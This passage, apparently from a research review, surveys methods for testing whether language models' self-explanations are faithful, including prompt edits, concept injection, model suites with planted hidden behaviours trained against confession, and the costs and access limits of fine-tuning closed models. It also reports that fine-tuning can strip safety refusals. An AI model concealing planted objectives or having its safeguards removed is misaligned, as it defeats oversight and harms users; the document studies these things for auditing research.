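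The ranking also depends on who writes the explanations. When Qwen wrote its own, the dots metric scored between 0.49 and 0.53, and paraphrasing did best overall, scoring between 0.51 and 0.67. The labels for these explanations are less reliable, because in two of the tasks Qwen's explanations often did not mention the edit. But developers want to evaluate explanations that models write themselves, and the dots metric did not lead on those.

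In an earlier preprint, Zaman and Srivastava reached a different conclusion. They counted ties as failures, found no metric that beat 0.50 throughout, and ranked paraphrasing as the most reliable. The new rule for ties can only raise a score, but paraphrasing's score for Qwen on object counting fell from 0.61 to 0.43, so something else in the scoring must have changed. In the published version, they warn that results depend heavily on whether a metric counts only decreases in the answer's probability or also counts increases.

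### Whether the edits took hold

All of these scores assume that the edited model uses the edited fact. Zaman and Srivastava checked this with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. If an edit has worked, the faithful explanation should have lower perplexity than the unfaithful one. This was true of nearly all FactCheck pairs and of smaller majorities in the multi-hop and counting tasks. It was true of fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because models have strong prior knowledge of capital cities that one line in a prompt doesn't override.

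If an edit fails and the model still treats Paris as the capital of France, the explanation labelled unfaithful may be the faithful one. Suppose a metric identifies the truly faithful explanation 90% of the time, but the labels are right for only 40% of pairs. Its measured diagnosticity would be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, below chance. If the labels were right for exactly half of the pairs, every metric would score 0.50.

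Zaman and Srivastava therefore call the analogy results unreliable. CC-SHAP's scores on that task, 0.32 for Qwen and 0.94 for Gemma, are not evidence of whether it is a good metric. Without the analogy task, the dots metric averages 0.74, cutting the reasoning short averages 0.63, and the others average between 0.48 and 0.53. Most of these metrics are therefore still poor at this test, and the strongest evidence comes from FactCheck, where the edits worked best.

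The metrics' scores depend heavily on how the model is edited. MEMIT worked much better than editing through the prompt on the analogy and counting tasks, but its success on FactCheck was almost 50% lower. With MEMIT, all the metrics scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on FactCheck, including the dots metric, which had scored 0.83 with edits in the prompt. On the analogy task, CC-SHAP scored only 0.13 for explanations after the answer and 0.25 for chains of thought. Because the edits worked better on that task, these scores are better evidence against CC-SHAP than the original result.

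The perplexity check has its own weakness. With in-context editing, the faithful explanation repeats a fact already in the prompt, so it should have lower perplexity whether or not that fact affected the model's answer. In one published example, the prompt gives 1978 as the year P. G. Wodehouse died and 2008 as the year *The Hunger Games* came out, followed by the question of whether the book was his favourite. The explanation matches the edit, using both dates to conclude that the book appeared after his death. This supports the answer "no", but the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.59.

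In-context editing needs no access to weights, so outsiders could use it on an API-only model. However, the versions of the metrics that work best need the probability of each possible answer, and the perplexity check needs the probability of every word in a supplied text. A tester could estimate an answer's probability by asking the same question many times, but distinguishing 0.90 from 0.85 with reasonable confidence would take about 350 runs for each probability. The framework can't evaluate hint tests or counterfactual edits to the question, because those need the model to write a new explanation after each change.

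### Adding a concept to the model's activity

The second approach changes a model's internal activity but not its weights or prompt. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a method called concept injection to add known patterns to the internal activity of Claude models, and asked whether the models detected the patterns.

1. Record the model's activity just before it responds to "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activity for other words. The difference is a pattern that represents bread.
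2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a "thought" into its activity.
3. Add the pattern at one layer, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injection before mentioning the word, then names the concept correctly in a coherent answer.

At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey also injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not start answering yes, so the result is not just a general tendency to agree.

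Most attempts failed. Patterns that were too weak usually went undetected, while those that were too strong made the concept take over the answer or garbled the text. With "ocean" injected, one response wrongly reported that nothing was detected, then showed the pattern's effect by adding that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing an explanation. He made Opus 4.1 begin a reply with an unrelated word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activity before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Its explanation therefore depended on its earlier activity, not only on the visible conversation. The altered explanation was still false, since Lindsey had chosen the word.

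Singh and colleagues question Lindsey's detection results. In his trials, the model's activity was unusual only when he had injected something, so a model that reacts to anything unusual would pass. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with nothing injected. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish prompts from injections. They couldn't run this test on Lindsey's models, which outsiders can't alter. General sensitivity to unusual activity wouldn't explain how Opus 4.1 named the right concept.

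### Open-Weight Masked Introspection

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, ran a larger test of this kind on eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, using questions from existing benchmarks. Each model processed a question once normally and once with part of its activity altered, for example by setting it to zero or rescaling it. Ferrara then asked the model whether its computation had changed and how confident it was.

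Three controls help to interpret the answers:

- **Sham runs** ask the same question when nothing has changed. In one set of runs, Mistral 7B reported a change in 94.9% of altered cases, which looks impressive until compared with 89.5% of sham cases.
- **Matched random changes** push the activity in a random direction, with the strength set so that the model's next-word probabilities shift as much as they do under the chosen change. A model that notices only general disruption should react to both.
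- **A text-only observer** is an unaltered copy of the model that sees only the visible text. If it can tell that something changed, the altered model could have worked it out from the text too.

Singh and colleagues had shown why a control like the third matters. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, models learned from examples in the prompt to predict labels computed from their own internal activity, which looked like introspection. A simple classifier given only the input words predicted the labels as well or better.

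Ferrara only partly carried out the controls. The random change matched the chosen change in effect in only one model, Qwen2.5 7B. In Mistral, the random change was about 40% more disruptive, and in the other six models the two changes matched only in size. In the main experiments, the question about the change came before the model had written anything, so the observer saw only the benchmark question and couldn't test whether the output revealed the change.

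The study made over 78,000 measurements and found no useful ability to detect the changes. The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered run gets a stronger report of a change than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Across 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was 0.5007, and a statistical test indicated that it was below 0.5015.

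That precise figure comes from only two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The comparison of all eight models has 508 usable pairs, between 10 and 94 per model, and its average is also at chance. Some models rarely gave answers the program could read, so their individual results are weak. Another 19,520 measurements, made on three models by altering other parts of the network at layers from 8 to 31, also showed nothing clearly above chance.

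### The signal inside the models

A null result could mean that the test could not detect correct reports. As a positive control, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5 7B to report changes, using a LoRA adapter and 800 examples. The copy then got all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs right, with changes it had not seen in training, so the procedure can detect correct reports. But the changes the copy learned to report replaced activity with a random pattern, whereas the main experiments mostly zeroed or rescaled existing activity.

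Ferrara also tested whether the changes had left anything for the models to report, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise altered runs from the model's activity. At the layer where the change was made, the probes were right 95.8% of the time for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. At later layers, including the last ones before the model writes its answer, they made no errors on 48 test cases.

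Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the verbal report. That is reasonable, but a probe can extract information that the model cannot use. The probe was trained on labelled examples of this exact change, while the ordinary models had probably never had to recognise one.

Qwen's stated confidence gave some indication of whether it had been altered. In every readable trial, it answered that nothing had changed, but its average confidence was 0.86 in sham runs and 0.62 in altered ones. Using confidence alone to distinguish the two gives an AUROC of 0.647.

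GLM-4 9B reported a change in 38% of runs with a random change, but in only 4 of 88 sham runs and 6 of 90 runs with the chosen change. Ferrara interprets this as the model reacting to disruption rather than having access to the altered component, which fits Singh and colleagues' argument. Even so, GLM's answers did contain information about some changes to its activity, so the finding of no detection applies only to the changes Ferrara selected.

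### Why the results differ

The two studies' results are less contradictory than they look:

| | Lindsey | Ferrara |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude models, with the best results from Opus 4 and 4.1 | Eight open-weight models, up to 15 billion parameters |
| Change | Adds a pattern for a specific concept | Mostly zeroes or rescales existing activity |
| Location and strength | Best of many layers and strengths | Mostly one fixed layer |
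| Question | Explains injection first | Asks whether the computation changed, in a fixed format |
| Success | Detects the injection and names the concept | Distinguishes altered runs from sham runs |

A 20% success rate with no false alarms corresponds to an AUROC of (1 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.60, or somewhat more if the model also detected injections it couldn't name. That is well above Ferrara's 0.5007 but still isn't reliable detection.

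Lindsey's other results suggest that several of these differences matter. Opus 4.1 noticed random patterns in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a higher strength, so changes without a recognisable meaning seem harder to detect. When Lindsey asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, only 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the concept. Most other Claude models did worse than Opus 4 and 4.1, and no model tested before its assistant training beat chance. Ferrara's models, changes and question were all less favourable to detection, so we can't tell from the two studies which difference mattered most.

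Training probably accounts for part of the gap. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection with no false positives, and they attribute the ability largely to the training that turns a model into an assistant. They also cite a study by Rivera and Africa in which fine-tuning with LoRA adapters raised detection to as much as 95.5% for concepts not used in training. That result agrees with Ferrara's positive control. An ordinary model may therefore fail to report a change only because nobody has trained it to do so.

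The wider evidence on whether models have special access to their own states is also mixed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October. In one study it describes, Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical. The models' judgements matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

### One known cause among many

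These methods provide ground truth about one change, but not about the rest of the reasoning. Suppose the edited model answers that Rihanna is not a singer because the prompt calls her a researcher. It might have inferred that a researcher is not a singer, or it might answer no whenever a new fact conflicts with the question. The explanation "She is a researcher" would count as faithful in both cases, though the two processes would give different answers for someone who is both a researcher and a singer.

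Injecting a known pattern into a model also lets researchers check only part of what the model reports. In one of Lindsey's examples, Opus 4.1 identified an injected pattern for capital letters as related to shouting and described it as "overly intense". Lindsey can check the identification against the pattern he injected, but he has nothing to check the description against, and he suggests the model may have made it up.

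A model's failure to report an injected change is also weak evidence about its ordinary explanations, because it might describe its usual reasons well but be unable to describe a disturbance that never occurs in normal use. Ferrara acknowledges that the study only indirectly supports conclusions about unaltered computation.

### Reading the activity instead of changing it

In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) try to check explanations of answers that nobody has interfered with. For two-step questions, they compare the explanation with what they decode from the model's internal activity. One question asks which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The answer is Sweden, and the intermediate step is Ingmar Bergman. If the explanation names Bergman, they look for him in the model's activity at a small set of layers where earlier research had located this step.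 If he appears there, the explanation counts as faithful.

Patchscopes, a tool for decoding a model's activity, inserts that activity into a new prompt and has the model describe it in words. In one case, a model correctly named William Chomsky as the father of Carol Chomsky's husband, but explained that her husband was Morris Halle. The decoded activity contained Noam Chomsky, her actual husband. A test that checked only whether the explanation contained the word "spouse" would have passed this explanation.

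For correct answers, explanations counted as faithful 48.4% of the time in the smallest Gemma 2 model and 68.8% in the largest. The correct intermediate step appeared in the model's internal activity for only 48% to 65% of correct answers across the models tested. Bhan and colleagues suggest that models sometimes take a shortcut from the question to the answer. Patchscopes may also have missed a step that was there, or the model may have stored it somewhere the researchers didn't look. Finding the step also doesn't prove that the model used it.

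For classification, Bhan and colleagues go further by removing the pattern for a concept named in the explanation, such as "sports events", and measuring how the probability of the answer changes. This tests whether the concept affects the answer, although removing its pattern could also disturb related concepts.

NeuroFaith's reference is therefore an interpretation of the network, unlike an edit or injection that the researchers made themselves. Bhan and colleagues tested NeuroFaith with known changes to the prompt, adapting Zaman and Srivastava's approach. In one test, they took questions the model had got wrong and supplied the correct intermediate step. This should help most when the model had that step wrong, so a good faithfulness measure should pick out explanations that reveal which step failed. They also tried supplying the second step and changing what the question asked for. On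 352 examples, NeuroFaith did better than the other available measures in six of nine comparisons. In two, its score was negative, meaning the explanations it classified as faithful were worse guides to the model's errors than those it classified as unfaithful.

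## What retraining costs and who is allowed to do it

Planting a rule in a model takes more than a training run. Researchers also have to write the training data, check that the model learned the rule, repeat the training to see how much of the result is due to chance, and start again for each new model. The designs in earlier sections differ a lot in how much of this work they require.

| Design | Training | How researchers check the answer key | Work for a new model |
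|---|---|---|---|
| Hint tests and simulatability | None | They compare the model's own answers | Ask the questions again |
| Remove and retrain (ROAR) | 2,700 runs in the 2018 study | There is no planted rule to check | Repeat every run |
| Planted words | One run with the markers for each rule and dataset, plus control runs without them | Accuracy on texts that contain the markers | Retrain |
| Known circuits | 86 small networks, usually one to eight hours each | They swap internal activity and compare the output with the program | Can't be done to an existing model |
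| Random preferences | One run for 100 characters | They estimate the learned weights from new choices | Fine-tune again |
| Hidden behaviours | 56 fine-tuned models | They try to trigger the behaviour and compare with the original model | Fine-tune the whole suite again |
| Edited facts in the prompt | None | They test whether the model relies on the edit | Repeat the edits and checks |

### Two bills from 2025

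*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports what OpenAI charged for two fine-tunes of GPT-4o-mini. The study tested whether fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training, but fine-tuning a model to explain itself faithfully involves the same kind of expense. Each run made five passes through 14,624 instructions with responses. The run on the Dolly dataset cost $37.95, and the other, which had shorter examples, cost $17.42.

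Each run therefore processed 73,120 examples, at 0.02 to 0.05 cents each. At that rate, one pass through the 5,000 choices that Plunkett and colleagues used to instill preferences would cost between $1.20 and $2.60 on GPT-4o-mini, if the examples are of similar length. The larger GPT-4o would have cost more, but the experiment was still one of the cheapest to train among studies of self-explanation, as well as one of the best controlled.

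One training run is rarely enough, though. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned each of two small open-weight models five times on each dataset, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, one copy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73% of a benchmark's harmful requests and another with 82%. Some of that gap came from random sampling when the models wrote their answers, but the scores also varied between seeds with sampling turned off. A researcher with only one copy of each model could easily mistake a gap of this size for an effect of the training data.

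Five runs instead of one would raise the two bills to $189.75 and $87.10. Because of this cost, Fraser and colleagues compared repeated fine-tunes of GPT-4o-mini only on the cheaper dataset. At their prices, a suite of 56 fine-tunes would cost $976 to $2,125 with one seed each, and $4,878 to $10,626 with five.

### An estimate for a suite of 56 models

AuditBench's 56 models are copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can train on rented computers. The following estimate uses the published numbers of models, documents and audits, but the other figures are round assumptions, including the prices:

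- Each document or conversation is 500 tokens long, and the model trains on it once.
- The training against confession takes 6,000 conversations per model.
- The researchers use LoRA adapters, which need about four arithmetic operations per parameter for each token.
- A rented GPU carries out 400 trillion operations a second and costs $3 an hour.
- Text written by a language model costs $5 per million tokens.

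A model that learns its behaviour from documents trains on 23 million tokens, and one that learns from conversations trains on 6 million. There are 28 models of each kind, so the total is 812 million tokens.

**70 billion × 4 × 812 million / 400 trillion = about 568,000 seconds, or 158 GPU-hours**

| Item | One seed | Five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Training the 56 models | $474 | $2,368 |
| Writing the documents and conversations that convey the behaviours | $1,505 | $1,505 |
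| Running 11,648 audits of 25,000 tokens each | $1,456 | $7,280 |
| Total | $3,435 | $11,153 |

Training is the smallest item with one seed, and with five seeds the audits cost about three times as much as training. The actual total would be higher because the estimate leaves out the text that the investigator agent reads, the replies of the models it questions, idle GPU time, and trial runs to find good settings. But even if training cost ten times as much, the one-seed total would stay under $8,000. For comparison, Gupta and colleagues' 86 small networks would cost about $260 to $2,060 to train at the same $3 an hour.

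The estimate also assumes that every training run works. When Kane and colleagues checked 13 of the Qwen models, only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour. At that rate, researchers who discarded and replaced every model that failed would need about 1.9 runs per accepted model, or 104 runs for a suite of 56. The rate is only a rough guide, because the check was strict and covered a different family of models.

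Wages are missing too, and they are probably the largest cost. Someone has to think of behaviours that are subtle but detectable, write prompts that trigger them, and read enough transcripts to notice errors like the one that made Sheshadri and colleagues retrain some of their models.

### What LoRA saves and what it doesn't

LoRA mainly saves memory. Full fine-tuning typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because it stores the gradient and some running averages as well as the weight. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes, or fourteen GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small adapter, so the same model needs 140 gigabytes for its weights in the usual 16-bit format, plus a little for the adapter. Compressing the weights to four bits each, as Fraser and colleagues did with their smaller models, reduces the 140 gigabytes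 to 35, which fits on one of those GPUs and leaves memory for training.

LoRA's saving in computation is smaller, roughly a third, because full fine-tuning takes about six operations per parameter for each token and LoRA takes about four. It also saves storage, since 56 full copies of the model would fill 7,840 gigabytes, while 56 adapters can share a single copy of the original.

Using an adapter doesn't reduce the rest of the work. The researchers still have to write the same data, check the same behaviours and run the same audits. They also have to look for good settings, as Atkinson and colleagues did when they tried 15 combinations. An adapter trained for one model can't simply be attached to the next one.

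LoRA can also limit what researchers can plant in a model. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes LoRA as cheaper and needing less data, but describes full fine-tuning as having higher potential quality because it adjusts every parameter. LoRA saves nothing in ROAR, which requires training new classifiers from random weights.

### Which closed models outsiders can still fine-tune

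These figures are useful only to someone who has permission to train the model. If the model is behind an API, its owner decides whether to give that permission, and owners have recently changed their policies in different directions.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in three steps. On May 7, 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2 it cut off those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs. They can keep using the models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI shuts down the base model.

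OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4o on the last possible day will have about a week to study the result. OpenAI had already scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and the reasoning model o4-mini for shutdown on October 23, 2026, according to an earlier version of its *Deprecations* notice.

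Google, by contrast, is opening more of its models to fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announce general availability of fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, 2026, eleven weeks after the model's release. Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's entries, lists the same change on October 19 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All four models are from Google's lighter Flash lines. Google's November announcements of Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon don't mention tuning, though it may follow later, as it did for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

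This applies only to Google's cloud platform. The company's separate Gemini API, which many individual developers use, lost its last tunable model in May 2025. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, last updated that November, said the company planned to bring tuning back.

Anthropic's models are much harder to fine-tune. A July 2026 version of AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists just one of them, Claude 3 Haiku, as available for fine-tuning on Amazon's cloud service, and only in a single region. That model dates from March 2024, so experiments on it would be weak evidence about the Claude models people use now, especially since Lindsey found that the ability to detect injected concepts differed widely even between newer Claude models.

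So an outsider can train a rule into a recent Gemini Flash model or an old, small Claude model. Existing OpenAI customers can also do this with one of the company's older models, but only for a few more weeks.

### What a fine-tuning service hides

Researchers with permission to fine-tune a model still have much less access than they would with open weights. In June 2025, OpenAI's interface offered Fraser and colleagues "supervised fine-tuning" without specifying the method. They could set the random seed and a batch size of up to 32. The service saved only the last three checkpoints of a five-pass run, so they couldn't test the model after one or two passes. That would be a serious limitation in a study of self-explanation, because the faithfulness of a model's reports can depend on how long it has trained, as it did for Qwen.

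Google's service lets customers save checkpoints after each pass. But Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists the training settings as the number of passes, the size of the adapter and a multiplier for the learning rate. Customers can't choose which layers to train, and whether the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's reports were faithful depended on that choice. If a fine-tuned Gemini model described its preferences badly, an outsider couldn't tell whether Gemini lacks the ability or Google's adapter stored the preferences in layers that don't help it describe them.

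A provider may also filter the training data or add its own safety measures. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning made their open-weight models more willing to comply with harmful requests but made GPT-4o-mini less willing. They inferred that OpenAI was adding safeguards during training or when the model answered, and the training log did record a safety evaluation. They considered this responsible of OpenAI, but it meant they could say little about what the fine-tuning itself had done.

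The same safeguards could also make the ground truth wrong for planted behaviours. Several of AuditBench's models do things a provider would want to prevent, such as inventing citations or favouring one country's interests. If hidden safeguards weakened such a behaviour during training, the planted behaviour would differ from the one researchers intended. If the safeguards acted only on the final output, the network might have learned the behaviour without ever showing it.

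Testing can also cause trouble with a model's provider. OpenAI warned Fraser and colleagues partway through their experiment that it had flagged their account for generating political campaign material. The likely cause was a set of ten benchmark questions about promoting political beliefs. The researchers couldn't resolve the problem before their deadline, so they dropped those questions and continued with the other 430.

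Supervised fine-tuning on Google Cloud leaves out the model's intermediate thinking tokens, according to the company's overview of its tuning methods. A researcher can therefore train Gemini on which condo Macbeth prefers, but not on how to reason towards that choice. The training might change Gemini's answers without changing its written reasoning. The reasoning would then look unfaithful, at least partly because of how the service trains.

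Google's reinforcement fine-tuning trains the model's reasoning. The model writes several attempts at each prompt, the customer's scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists two supported models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Querying a tuned Gemini 3 model costs 1.5 times as much as querying the original, which adds to the cost of a study with thousands of test questions.

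No fine-tuning service for a closed model lets outsiders see inside it. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, know of no closed model that gives outsiders access to its internal states. They know of none since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, another early model, that provides the probability of any word the user chooses. Some of the metrics that Zaman and Srivastava tested need those probabilities. Without access to internal states, nobody outside OpenAI can check GPT-4o's reports about Macbeth for causal bypassing.

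### When the model is retired

A fine-tuned model on a company's servers is available only while the company keeps the base model running. The copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that reported their random preferences in 2025 will be unavailable from January 14, 2027. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but it doesn't promise this. Other researchers will be able to reanalyse any answers that Plunkett and colleagues saved, but not to ask the models new questions, such as whether a report changes when Macbeth's preferences change.

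Repeating the training won't solve the problem, because the same base models become unavailable too. Fine-tuning a Gemini or Qwen model on the same examples would be worthwhile, but it would be a new experiment, so a different result wouldn't show that the original was wrong.

Google's models have the same problem on a different schedule. In the Google forum thread *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, a user named Cristobal found that a tuned model was due to expire with its base model on February 5, 2026, and asked whether each retirement would mean paying for the tuning again. Google replied that the model remained supported for the time being, and a later Google Cloud schedule gave June 1 as the retirement date. Under that schedule, Google blocks new access to a model, including for tuning, a month before retirement and then withdraws the model completely.

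This leaves little time for research. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists a retirement date of May 19, 2027 or later. Fine-tuning for that model became generally available in October 2026, so newcomers can count on only about six months in which to start.

Model shutdowns also limit tests that don't involve training. OpenAI shuts down the original GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after the date on that version. Michaelov and colleagues give an older example, in which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of identifying prime numbers shifted by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Both versions of GPT-3.5 are now gone, so nobody can investigate why its score changed.

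With an open-weight model, researchers can keep the exact weights, their adapters and the software they used, so the experiment doesn't depend on a company running the model for years. A company can still take down the download page, and differences in hardware can change some outputs, so Michaelov and colleagues advise storing a copy and recording the set-up.

### Reasons to restrict access

Fine-tuning is an effective way to remove a model's safeguards. Fraser and colleagues describe a study by Zhan and colleagues that did this to GPT-4 with 340 examples. In another study, by Lermen and Rogers-Smith, fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and a second open-weight model refused only about 1% of unsafe instructions, while the originals refused all of them. Even harmless data can weaken safeguards, so screening out dangerous examples isn't enough. Other customers can try to train in harmful behavior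 through the same service that researchers use to give a model a preference for dark condos.

Companies have commercial reasons too. Michaelov and colleagues attribute part of the growing secrecy about closed models to competition between products. Keeping old models running also takes money and effort. OpenAI said the October shutdowns were meant to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose the right model. It gave no reason in its notice about closing the fine-tuning service, so it's unclear how much safety had to do with that decision.

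Michaelov and colleagues argue that researchers can't draw most conclusions about a closed model from its outputs. The version may change without notice, the product may add hidden prompts and filters to the model, and the output omits information that many tests need. They accept closed models as evidence that something is possible, because a single example is enough for that. They consider closed models unsuitable for work on internal mechanisms, and open weights sometimes insufficient, because some questions also require the training data. They advise researchers to use open-weight models wherever possible, and want reviewers to be able to reject papers that ignore these problems.

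This is good advice for research on language models in general, but it's less helpful when the question is whether one particular closed model explains itself faithfully. A bank that uses Claude to assess loans needs to know whether Claude's explanations are faithful, and it can't learn that from even a careful study of Qwen. Michaelov and colleagues make an exception for studies of the systems people use, but the exception doesn't give researchers any more access to those systems.

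The safety argument against offering unrestricted fine-tuning to everyone is strong, but it is weaker when access is limited to selected researchers, because developers already make exceptions of this kind. Google lets approved organisations use special versions of Gemini for defensive cybersecurity, and Anthropic lifts some of Claude's restrictions for verified organisations. A similar scheme could cover researchers who want to plant harmless preferences. Google also still offers fine-tuning, which suggests that a company can manage the risk, at least for its smaller models.

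### Ways round the limit

The easiest substitute is an open-weight model, and fine-tuning one has become simpler. In March 2026, Amazon added 12 of them to a service that fine-tunes models without the customer having to manage servers (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). They range from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. For researchers who need to see inside a model but can't afford the hardware, Michaelov and colleagues point to the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart, which give free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models.

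It is uncertain how well findings from open models carry over to closed ones. Atkinson and colleagues repeated the preference experiment on Qwen and Gemma and got different patterns from the two families. If open models differ that much from each other, there's little reason to expect results from either family to hold for GPT or Claude. An open model used as a substitute may also lack the ability being studied. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected changes to its own activity in Lindsey's tests, but someone who had studied only Ferrara's eight open-weight models might have concluded that language models can't do this at all.

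Substitutes are more useful for testing tools. If an auditing tool fails to find a clear planted behaviour in Llama, its makers should have to explain why it would work on a closed model. The cost estimate above suggests that a university group could afford to run such a test and others could afford to repeat it.

Developers can run the same studies on their own closed models because they have the weights, the training methods and the full reasoning text. Anthropic has used that access to plant a hidden objective and to inject concepts into Claude. But the company decides which experiments to run and which to publish, and outsiders can't add a missing control. Singh and colleagues proposed a control for Lindsey's injection experiments but could run it only on open-weight models. Money and time also limit developers, which is why Anthropic ran its paraphrasing experiment on a pre-final snapshot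 of Claude Opus 4.5.

In a newer arrangement, staff of an outside organisation work inside the company as embedded evaluators. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

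It isn't clear whether any of these evaluators may train models. Employee-like access could include training, but permission to read internal documents and query unreleased models doesn't imply permission to fine-tune a copy on the company's computers. Without training, the evaluators could still run simulatability tests and, if they can access the model's internal activity, injection experiments. They could not plant random preferences or build a suite of models with hidden behaviours.

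Embedded evaluators could fill much of the gap if they can train models. They could plant a rule in a current Claude or GPT model, keep it secret from the team whose explanation method they are testing, and publish how often the method found it. Other outsiders still couldn't repeat the experiment. A developer could partly fix this by keeping the models with planted rules running behind an API and letting anyone test explanations against them. This wouldn't reveal weights or allow fine-tuning, but the company would have to keep those models available after it retires the product.
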